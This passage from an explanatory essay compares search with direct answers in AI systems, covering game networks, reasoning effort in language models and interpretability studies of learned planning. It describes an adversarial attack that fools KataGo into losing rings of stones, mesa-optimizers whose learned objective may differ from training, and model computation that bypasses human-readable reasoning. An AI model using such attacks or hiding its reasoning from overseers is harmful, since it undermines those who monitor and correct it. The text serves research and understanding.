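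Zhang and colleagues adjusted the network's temperature, which controls how strongly it favors its most probable move, much like $\tau$ in AlphaZero. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, a temperature near zero raised the chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position. The gain was more than 5 points in some positions, probably because the random picks there included serious blunders.

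Voting corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. Similarly, a model trained on the advice of a hundred retail consultants could avoid the errors peculiar to each consultant but still repeat any that they all learned at business school.

This result shows that a policy trained by imitation can exceed its teachers' level, but it is only weak evidence against Millidge's claim. The positions were mostly new, but the winning moves were ones the human players already tended to find. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors skill denoising, and distinguishes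 it from skill selection and skill generalization.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning can train a policy without examples from a teacher. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy network for an online strategy game in which two armies hunt for each other's base on a partly hidden map. The network started from random parameters and played only against itself, and its only reward was for winning or losing. It had just 15 million parameters and chose an action every half-second on a laptop, without search.

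Over two months of public play, the policy came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a handwritten program that tries about thirty kinds of plan each turn and uses the first that applies. The game generates a new map every time, so the policy faced cases it had never seen, and no human demonstration limited how well it could play.

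However, reinforcement learning can only reward success that happens during training. An untrained network almost never captured a base at the normal distance of 17 steps or more, so Straka and colleagues began with bases two to six cells apart and gradually moved them further apart.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, ran into a similar limit when they used self-play to improve Leela's strongest single-pass chess network. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and the best version gained about 17 rating points. In 71 per cent of the original network's failures, the correct move was its second choice. Training corrected many near misses, but no puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5 per cent. A move that the policy rarely tries has little chance to earn a reward. The training lasted only about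 two thousand steps, so a longer run might have solved some of these too.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8 per cent of them but was 258 rating points weaker than the original in whole games. Improving a policy on one set of questions can evidently make it worse on others.

### New combinations and unknown methods

The same difficulty explains why new combinations can be harder to learn than their parts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a model can carry out every step but picks the right next one only a fifth of the time. It will produce a complete solution about once in 9.8 million ($5^{10}$) attempts, so a trainer who rewards only complete solutions would almost never have anything to reward.

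In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) studied three small language models. Some could reliably carry out each basic operation in a synthetic task, but reinforcement learning didn't improve them at combining the operations, because they never produced a full solution during training. They began to learn after being given a modest number of worked combinations. Qu also reviews an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$, which the earlier training had withheld, and the skill transferred to new settings. So policies can learn new combinations, but knowing the individual operations doesn't guarantee that they will.

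Models do worse when a question requires a skill that was missing from their training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic skills for organizing data along one dimension, then asked them to build a k-d tree, which organizes points in several dimensions. Building one requires splitting points along a chosen dimension, which the training had not included, and the basic skills did not transfer strongly.

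When no one knows how to solve a problem, there are no solutions to imitate and few successes to reward. Reinforcement learning can still discover methods that people didn't have. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that went against centuries of conventional wisdom. But AlphaGo was searching when it chose the move, so it's a poor example of what a policy can do alone. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, but they work at length before answering. The evidence for direct answers is weakest for questions that need a new method, although once training has found the method, a policy can use it to answer immediately.

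### When search fails on the same questions

Practical searches have blind spots too, although all this seems to favor search for unfamiliar questions. The best-documented blind spot is in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which combines a network with MCTS much as AlphaZero does. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

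The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a better Go player than KataGo. One member of the team learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against these versions and against two programs of their own, one that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence and one that used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how often ring attacks won.

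| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

The results for the two largest searches come from only 50 games each, and the later programs faced different adversaries, so small differences between rows mean little. But search clearly helped the 2022 version, though it did not remove the weakness. Even with ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo lost most of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Search worked much better against some other attacks. Another adversary beat the nine-round program in 81 per cent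 of games at 512 simulations per move, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096.

KataGo's search has a correct model of the game, the rules of Go, so the likely problem is a bad evaluation, as with the fortress that Stockfish misjudged. If the network rates an endangered ring as safe, nearly every line looks winning, and the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the ring. A search through every possible continuation would find the capture, as Millidge's claim implies, but no computer could complete one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the gap, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to check whether its rings can be captured.

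Search can correct a bad evaluation if the error shows up within the moves it examines. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes an unusual chess position that AlphaZero's value network rated as winning for White. Search correctly lowered the estimate to a draw. After AlphaZero was trained from such puzzle positions, the network rated the position as a draw without search.

Errors in the world model are harder to correct, because searching further only produces more predictions from the same faulty model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the predictions of MuZero's learned model could become less accurate for policies that behaved differently from the one that had collected the data. The search failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout when it ran without the policy network, which normally keeps it near familiar situations.

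Millidge's chess program avoids this problem because the rules of chess are exact and known. The shop owner's oracle would have to learn its predictor from the records of other shops, most of which tried ordinary things. If it searched for a plan unlike any of theirs, it would rely on the predictions it had the least evidence for, and more computing time would not add evidence. The owner would learn more by trying the plan on one shelf for a month.

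## Language models that answer at once and after reasoning

Most people who want advice from an AI ask a language model, which can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Comparing the two is the closest equivalent in language to testing Leela with and without its simulations, because the network stays the same and only its computation at runtime changes. The comparison is less clean because the reasoning is more output from the same network, with no separate search procedure to switch off.

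### How a model learns to give advice

Training usually has three stages. *Pretraining* teaches the network to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, by reducing

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Much of this text records people deciding what to do. A forum thread about a failing café might contain the owner's figures, six suggestions, an argument about the rent, and a post a year later about what worked. A network that predicts the end of such threads from their beginnings has to pick up some of the connections between a shop's troubles and their remedies.

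A pretrained network only continues text, so it might follow the shop owner's question with another question or with a careless reply of the kind common on forums. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on questions paired with good answers. In Amos's terms, this is amortization from solved cases, and the people who wrote the answers did any planning behind them.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable:

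$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. In maths and programming, the score can come from checking the result. For advice it usually comes from ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the trainers fit a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer.

For a maths problem, the score measures what the asker wants, but raters mostly judge a shop owner's plan by reading it. Nobody follows thousands of shops for a year to find out which advice made them profitable. A policy trained on these ratings therefore amortizes the search for answers that raters approve of, which only partly overlaps with the search for profitable plans.

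### One answer without reasoning

Suppose the owner sells $20,000 worth of toys a month. The toys cost her $12,000, the rent is $5,000 and wages are $4,000, so she loses $1,000. She gives these figures to a model with reasoning turned off and asks what to do.

The network processes the whole question in parallel and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 150-word answer takes about 200 of these passes, so "answering at once" means a single pass only if the answer is one token long. But the most important choice often comes early. If the answer begins "Start by renegotiating your lease", the model chose the lease within the first few passes, and the reasons it generates afterward can't change that choice.

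That is decent advice for shops in general, but it may not be enough for hers, because a 10 per cent rent cut saves $500, half of what she loses. With reasoning turned on, the model could do the sums before recommending anything. It might work out that she needs a 20 per cent rent cut to break even. It might also work out that a 10 per cent price rise would give her a $1,000 profit if she kept all her customers, and that she would still break even if she lost a tenth of them. A model that recommends the price rise on this basis has planned, because it chose between actions by their predicted results.

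Whether models really gain this much from writing things down depends on the question, and the clearest measurements come from mathematics.

### Competition problems with and without reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on 907 fairly easy problems from school mathematics competitions. He first had to find problems that the models hadn't memorized. On several well-known sets, Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90 per cent of problems correctly, regardless of difficulty, which suggested that it was recalling the answers. On the new set, its success rate fell steadily as the problems got harder, as expected if it was working out the answers.

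The prompt contained ten examples and an instruction to give only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to give the answer next. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2 per cent of the problems this way and 90.6 per cent with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. It got about 500 problems wrong without reasoning and about 85 with it, and a few of those 85 are probably errors in the answer key.

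Without reasoning, it solved a problem about how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which a standard formula gives as $7 \times 5 \times 3 \times 1 = 105$. It failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, although this only requires checking nine possible first digits, of which eight work. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that a model answering directly is better at recognizing a type of problem than at working through cases.

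Greenblatt also gave models extra text that contained no reasoning. When he put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45 to 51 per cent. Three hundred words of dummy Latin worked equally well, and so did repeating the problem five times. On generated arithmetic problems, ten repetitions raised the score from about 46 to 60 per cent. Small older models such as Claude Haiku 3 gained almost nothing.

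Filler tokens can help because the network does some computation at every token it reads, and later tokens can use the results. But in an ordinary transformer, filler adds parallel computation, not extra sequential steps. Filler recovers about 6 of the 45 percentage points that reasoning adds, so most of the benefit of reasoning probably comes from writing down intermediate results and using them.

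The filler contains no candidates or evaluations, yet more runtime computation improved the answers. We therefore can't infer that a model is searching just because it does better with more computation.

### How long a task can be

The percentage of problems a model solves depends heavily on the choice of problems. Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) instead estimates a *time horizon*, the time a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The method fits a curve to the model's success rate against human completion time and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

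Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes without chain of thought, and Greenblatt found that the horizon of leading models had been doubling every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical entrant in the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, would need. Greenblatt thought these estimates looked roughly reasonable but would have preferred to time real people.

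At that rate, a model released ten months later would have a horizon of 7 to 8 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, well above this, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which is more comparable to Greenblatt's because it used only maths.

The estimate for Astra is unreliable. The researchers ran it on 37 sets of tasks, and it scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, leaving few failures to fit a curve to. On the 31 sets with short answers, the raw fit gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers thought this was implausible, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This brought the horizon down to 19 minutes, with a confidence interval from 8 minutes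 to an hour. The main evidence given for the assumption, in reply to a commenter, was that Astra does badly on some much shorter tasks.

In the raw fit, Astra succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about one minute. Including the imaginary tasks raises this to a minute and a half. Because they change it so little, this figure is probably more trustworthy than the one for a lower success rate, although its confidence interval runs from 29 seconds to four and a half minutes. Someone who needs reliable answers can therefore expect them from Astra only on tasks that take a person a minute or two, unless it reasons first.

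| Task, answered without reasoning | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten look-ups | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition maths | 77% |
| Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging balls on pegs | 70% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| "Hash", which requires serial reasoning | 20% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku | 15% |

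Long computations seem to be hard for direct answers whether or not they involve choosing between alternatives. Some of Astra's low scores are on puzzles where one entry restricts the others, so a person would try a number, work out the consequences and sometimes go back. But Astra also scores low on hash, where the difficulty is carrying out many steps in order, and fairly well on chess puzzles, so an inability to search when answering at once doesn't explain the results.

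The maths problems are evidently Greenblatt's or nearly the same, since the set has 897 problems and is labelled "ryan_math". When the researchers added filler that counted to 500, Astra's score rose by 12.4 points to about 89.5 per cent, without any written reasoning. Less than a year earlier, in November 2025, the older Opus 4.5 had needed thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach 90.6 per cent on almost the same problems.

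However, Astra may not answer in a single ordinary pass. The news site Forkast reports that it uses recurrent depth, which generally means running the text through some of the same layers repeatedly. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts a proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to measure the longest chain of computation that never passes through something people can read, such as written reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits the length of this chain. Recurrence can lengthen it without adding text, so part of Astra's improvement may come from extra computation at runtime that people can't read.

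### Work tasks and effort settings

The gap is much smaller on some other tasks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a test based on OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Opus 4.5, which got twice as many maths problems right when it reasoned, had an Elo rating of 1452 on this test with reasoning and 1419 without. A 33-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 55 per cent, and given the margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large.

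This may be partly because professional tasks resemble the training data more. A model has seen many market summaries and project plans, and a good summary or plan mostly follows a familiar pattern. But "without reasoning" also means something different here, because the model works over many turns. In a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort and 60 for Claude Opus 5. Over that many turns, a model can write a draft, see what its tools return and correct its mistakes. Its earlier work then serves much of the purpose of a chain of thought, so the small gap isn't good evidence that direct answers are enough for professional work.

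*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compares nine conventional and reasoning models on a wider range of tasks, including calendar planning, navigation and NP-hard problems. All of the tasks can benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its advantage isn't limited to mathematics.

Many recent models let the user choose how much reasoning they do. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests:

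| Reasoning effort | Index score |
|---|---|
| Low | 43 |
| Medium | 52 |
| High | 55 |
| Extra high | 55 |
| Maximum | 57 |

Going from low to medium effort adds 9 points, and the settings above medium together add only 5 more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* lists a score of 45 with reasoning off, which is higher than the score at low effort. The two pages may use different versions of the index, so this is only weak evidence that a little reasoning is worse than none.

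### Search around a model and search written by it

In these comparisons, nobody controls how the model uses its extra tokens. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested two methods that definitely involve search. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer with the architecture of Google's Gemini models. Its training data consisted only of games written out as text, so it can't hold a conversation.

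Given a position, the model, called MAV, lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning after each, then names the best move. It can also write out the position a move leads to, so one network supplies both the prediction function and the scores in Karnofsky's loop. MAV predicted the next position correctly 99.6 per cent of the time on randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play.

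In *external search*, an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls MAV whenever it needs moves, values or the next position. In chess, the program needs no separate copy of the rules. The next table compares MAV alone with two sizes of search. Each game has its own rating scale, where zero is the rating of a basic MCTS that runs 100 simulations and evaluates positions by playing random moves.

| Game | MAV alone | 100 simulations | 500 simulations |
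|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1317 | 1435 | 1592 |
| Chess960 | 1213 | 1377 | 1506 |
| Connect Four | 98 | 342 | 445 |
| Hex | 713 | 884 | 1048 |

The search versions use a better way of reading MAV's estimates, which accounts for a little of the improvement (50 rating points in chess). With this method, MAV has a rating of 1367 without search and 1707 with 2,000 simulations. Given that 340-point difference, the version with search would score about 88 per cent against the version without.

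MAV learned Connect Four from a dedicated program, but would score only about 64 per cent against the basic search, which uses only the rules of the game. In chess, it would win essentially every game against the same search. Schultz and colleagues suspect that the relative complexity of the games explains the difference. Connect Four has at most seven moves in any position, so even a crude search covers a good part of the important lines of play.

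In *internal search*, the model carries out the search in the text it generates, without an outer program. Schultz and colleagues built small search trees using Stockfish's evaluations, wrote each one out as a long line of text, and trained MAV to produce such text. Given a position, the model lists the best moves, writes the position after each, evaluates the replies, and carries the results back to the starting position before choosing a move. In one example, MAV ranked a move to d6 first before searching. After following its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

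The model followed the procedure closely, producing a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 sampled positions. It also played better as Schultz and colleagues allowed larger trees.

But writing a search out is an expensive way to search. A tree that follows $b$ moves from each position to a depth of $d$ contains

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

positions beyond the first. The largest trees in the playing tests had $b=4$ and $d=2$, which comes to 20 positions. With $b=5$ and $d=3$ there would be 155, and Schultz and colleagues had to leave such trees out of the training data because the text was too long for the model. The external program can run 2,000 simulations because it keeps the tree in memory and shows the model one position at a time.

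Reasoning in ordinary language has an advantage over this kind of tree because one sentence can apply to many candidates. If the model works out that the shop's rent would have to fall by a fifth to close the gap, it can dismiss every plan that relies only on a small rent cut. That may remove billions of the owner's 200 trillion combinations without examining any of them individually.

### Training search back into direct answers

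Once a model has found good answers by reasoning or search, trainers can teach it to give them directly. They train it on the questions and final answers, without the intermediate steps. This is called distillation, and AlphaZero's policy network learns from AlphaZero's searches in much the same way.

Schultz and colleagues distilled one small piece of search in this way. DeepMind's earlier chess model needed Stockfish's help to finish won games. Schultz and colleagues added Stockfish's choice of move to MAV's training data, and MAV learned to output that move itself, so it could finish won games reliably without an engine at runtime.

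MAV's overall strength also comes from distillation, since its estimates for chess moves imitate Stockfish's. The loss is larger here. On a scale tied to published engine ratings, MAV alone reached 2923, while full-strength Stockfish with two seconds per move reached 3474. The 551-point difference only roughly measures what distillation lost, because the labels didn't necessarily come from searches of that length.

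Distillation also keeps only what is in the examples. The written search trees contained good moves but not the quickest wins, and the internal-search model went back to moving its pieces aimlessly in winning positions, although it could finish such games before this training. Schultz and colleagues had to stop those games once one side was far enough ahead.

Training can also make unfamiliar questions familiar. In ordinary chess, MAV and DeepMind's older network were rated almost equally, at 1367 and 1370. In Chess960, MAV was rated 70 points higher, perhaps because its training had included games with shuffled starting positions. Only about a tenth of the chess positions MAV met in the tests were in its training data, and almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 were, so it wasn't simply repeating Stockfish's answers from that data.

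A distilled answer also gives the user less to check. If the model writes that a tenth of the shop owner's customers might leave after a price rise, she can object that hers are unusually loyal. With only the recommendation to raise prices, she doesn't know which assumption to question.

### Whether a chain of thought is a search

The model that writes out chess trees is certainly searching. It generates candidates, evaluates them and chooses by the results, and the text shows each step. Ordinary chains of thought are harder to judge because of how models learn to write them. In the simplest form of this training, the model produces some reasoning $r$ and then an answer $a$, and the score depends only on the answer:

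$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(r,a) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,a)\big].$$

Training reinforces any text that tends to come before correct answers, whether it compares plans, does long division or restates the question, so the text doesn't have to be a search.

Reasoning before answering can reasonably be described as a longer amortized computation, because the same trained policy produces every token, including those that propose, judge or abandon a plan. On this view, the model has learned what good deliberation looks like and reproduces it, as it would a good business letter. Reasoning and answering directly would then differ only in the number of passes through the model, and Greenblatt's filler results show that extra computation can help even when the text is meaningless.

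This describes how the model produces each step, but it doesn't exclude search. AlphaZero also uses an amortized network at every step of its search. Whether the model is searching depends on whether its evaluations affect its choice. One could test this by taking the shop model's reasoning just before it reaches a conclusion and changing the sums so that the price rise loses money. If the model then recommends something else, it was choosing by predicted profit. If it still recommends the price rise, something other than the comparison determined its choice.

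By that standard, the answer can differ between questions, even for the same model. Models do much better on hard questions when they have room to reason, as premise 3 of the original argument predicts. But they show the same improvement on questions that need only a long calculation, so we can't infer from its size how much of the reasoning is search.

### Yudkowsky's remark about search depth

In a 2021 discussion, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what it would mean to "crank up" an AI. Yudkowsky replied that it meant running the system with larger bounds on its loops, over more processors. He said that "you cannot just run GPT-3 at a greater search depth", as one can with MuZero. This was partly why he thought AI with general human-level abilities was unlikely to look exactly like GPT-3. He expected the dangerous systems to have a setting that could be turned up to make them more capable.

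Language models now have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it from low to maximum increases Astra's index score from 43 to 57. Yudkowsky was right that plain GPT-3 lacked something important, but he was reluctant to guess in public what the missing piece would be, so it would be unfair to hold him to a particular mechanism.

A reasoning model's effort setting works differently from MuZero's simulation setting. MuZero's designers wrote its search procedure, and the setting controls how many simulations it runs. A reasoning model's effort setting affects how much text the model writes, but training determines how the model uses that text. It may examine more plans, check one plan twice, or repeat the same arithmetic, so a higher setting doesn't necessarily mean a deeper search. Raising either setting also doesn't always improve results. Astra scored the same at high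 and extra-high effort, and MuZero's results got slightly worse when it ran far more simulations than usual.

Yudkowsky also told Ngo that a mathematician built on something like GPT-3 would need an "Alpha-Zero-like outer framework to supply the direction of search". Reasoning models have weakened the case for such a framework, because a model can now direct its own work by writing out its reasoning. An outer program that samples many attempts or manages several agents can still improve on what the model does alone, as MCTS did for MAV.

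### New results in mathematics

Open problems are the furthest from anything a model could have learned to answer directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, presented two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, which mathematicians have studied for well over a century. Without reasoning, the same model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about half an hour.

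A language model can't write a long proof in one forward pass. Even without reasoning first, it would need thousands of passes to write ten pages, and each pass could use the lemmas already written, so the proof itself serves as a chain of thought. Readers also can't infer much from the finished proof about the total computation used, because the same proof could come from a single long attempt or from the one success among a thousand attempts.

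Mathematics is unusually well suited to repeated attempts because a computer can check a formal proof. A model that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts can still be useful if someone pays for the attempts. The shop owner could also ask for thousands of plans, but she has no automatic way to tell which one works.

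## Search learned inside a network

Training may have built a search procedure into the networks that give direct answers, even though nobody programmed one. A language model that recommends a price rise in its first few words might already have compared it with a rent cut somewhere in its layers. If direct answers are good only because of hidden comparisons like this, premise 3 is true and its critics have overlooked the search.

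### The definition of an optimizer

Much of this debate starts from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The paper calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible network parameters. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a *mesa-optimizer*. Nobody chooses a mesa-optimizer's objective directly, so it may differ from the objective used in training.

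The definition depends on how a system works inside, so good performance doesn't show that a system meets it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any algorithm. The cap's designer did the searching. Similarly, strong play by a chess policy network doesn't show whether the network itself searches. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

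Researchers have looked for learned search through three kinds of evidence:

- The network represents moves it hasn't made yet, so a simple calculation on its activations (the numbers passing through it) can predict them.
- Editing these representations changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.
- The network does better when it has more computation for the same problem.

All of this evidence together falls somewhat short of the definition of search, which also requires rival candidates and some way of scoring them. A network could form one plan, improve it and follow it without ever comparing it with another. A benefit from extra computation isn't specific to search either, since filler tokens also helped with long sums in Greenblatt's tests.

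### Sokoban agents trained without a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no planner and no separate model of what each move does. The recurrent network ran through its three layers three times before every move and kept its internal state from one move to the next. It solved 99 per cent of the ordinary test levels.

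Guez and colleagues then made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network kept running on the unchanged board. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network, without a state laid out like the board, did not improve. They defined planning by behaviour, including good use of extra thinking time, so they did not need to know what the network was doing with that time.

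In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent of this type. Each of its layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained *linear probes*, which make predictions from weighted sums of these numbers. One probe predicted which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off the square. Another predicted the agent's own path. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. Across the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

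When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the routes came steadily closer to what it later did. In some levels, they saw the agent extend a route forward from a box or backward from a target, then replace a route that turned out to be blocked.

They also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the activation pattern that a probe associated with "never" at squares on the short route, and the pattern for going the long way at the start of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which layer they edited. Random patterns of similar size worked about 30 per cent of the time. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

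Finally, they compared copies of the network saved during early training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more extra levels it solved when given more time to compute.

#### Plans and searches

All this shows that the agent makes plans and uses them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

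They found strong evidence that an agent with the same design makes plans. A probe could predict over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. The agent also sometimes walked in circles early in a level, although it lost points for every step. Making it stand still for the first six steps removed about 75 per cent of these circles, so most of them were probably to get more computation before an irreversible push.

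But they could not find a representation of how good each plan was. The thinking time a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions A* search explored on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same network and worked out much of its procedure:

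1. The network stores routes in groups of activations called path channels. Most of these stand for one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction.
2. Short pieces of route appear next to boxes and targets.
3. Each pass through the layers extends these pieces by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
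4. Obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route take its place.
5. Where two routes give different directions for the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one suppressed the other within a few steps. Removing the connections responsible for the suppression left both routes active. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

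Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The case that it searches is good, since it holds rival routes, eliminates blocked ones and selects one of the rest. The case for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. Training penalized every step, but the values in the path channels do not measure a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because routes grow from both ends and the shorter one connects first. The researchers could make the agent choose the longer of two routes by exploiting this timing, so its preference for short routes comes from how the search runs rather than from a score for length.

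A learned search can also be weaker than an explicit one. The best network from Guez and colleagues solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94 per cent in ten hours.

### Future moves in Leela's policy network

Leela's policy network has no recurrence and chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers, with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network considers later moves during that pass.

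"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the chess network Leela on about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker version of Leela did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect whether it chooses that move.

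The test for this is called *activation patching*:

1. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run Leela on both boards.
3. Run it on the original board again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how much less probable the correct move becomes.

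The measure is the drop in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives the correct move. About two-thirds of the way through the network, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

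They then traced how this information reaches the first move. Transformers move information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in a late layer often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Removing this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

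Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. When a rook made the third move, for example, the researchers blocked the information that the "rook heads" carried from the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, while blocking heads for other pieces did little. So Leela apparently used the consequences of the third move, not just its location.

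A probe predicted with 92 per cent accuracy where the third move would land. The same kind of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the trained network had learned.

This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead along one line of play in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say that comparing several lines might be called search, but they did not test whether Leela does this.

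*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were weighing the two lines by their later moves. Cruz also found signs that Leela considers the fifth and seventh moves, although the evidence for the seventh was hard to interpret and that move seemed close to the limit of its look-ahead.

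### Winning moves that Leela finds and drops

Even when Leela looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer through the part of Leela that normally turns the final layer's output into a move. This gave them a chess player for each layer, and they entered these players in a tournament.

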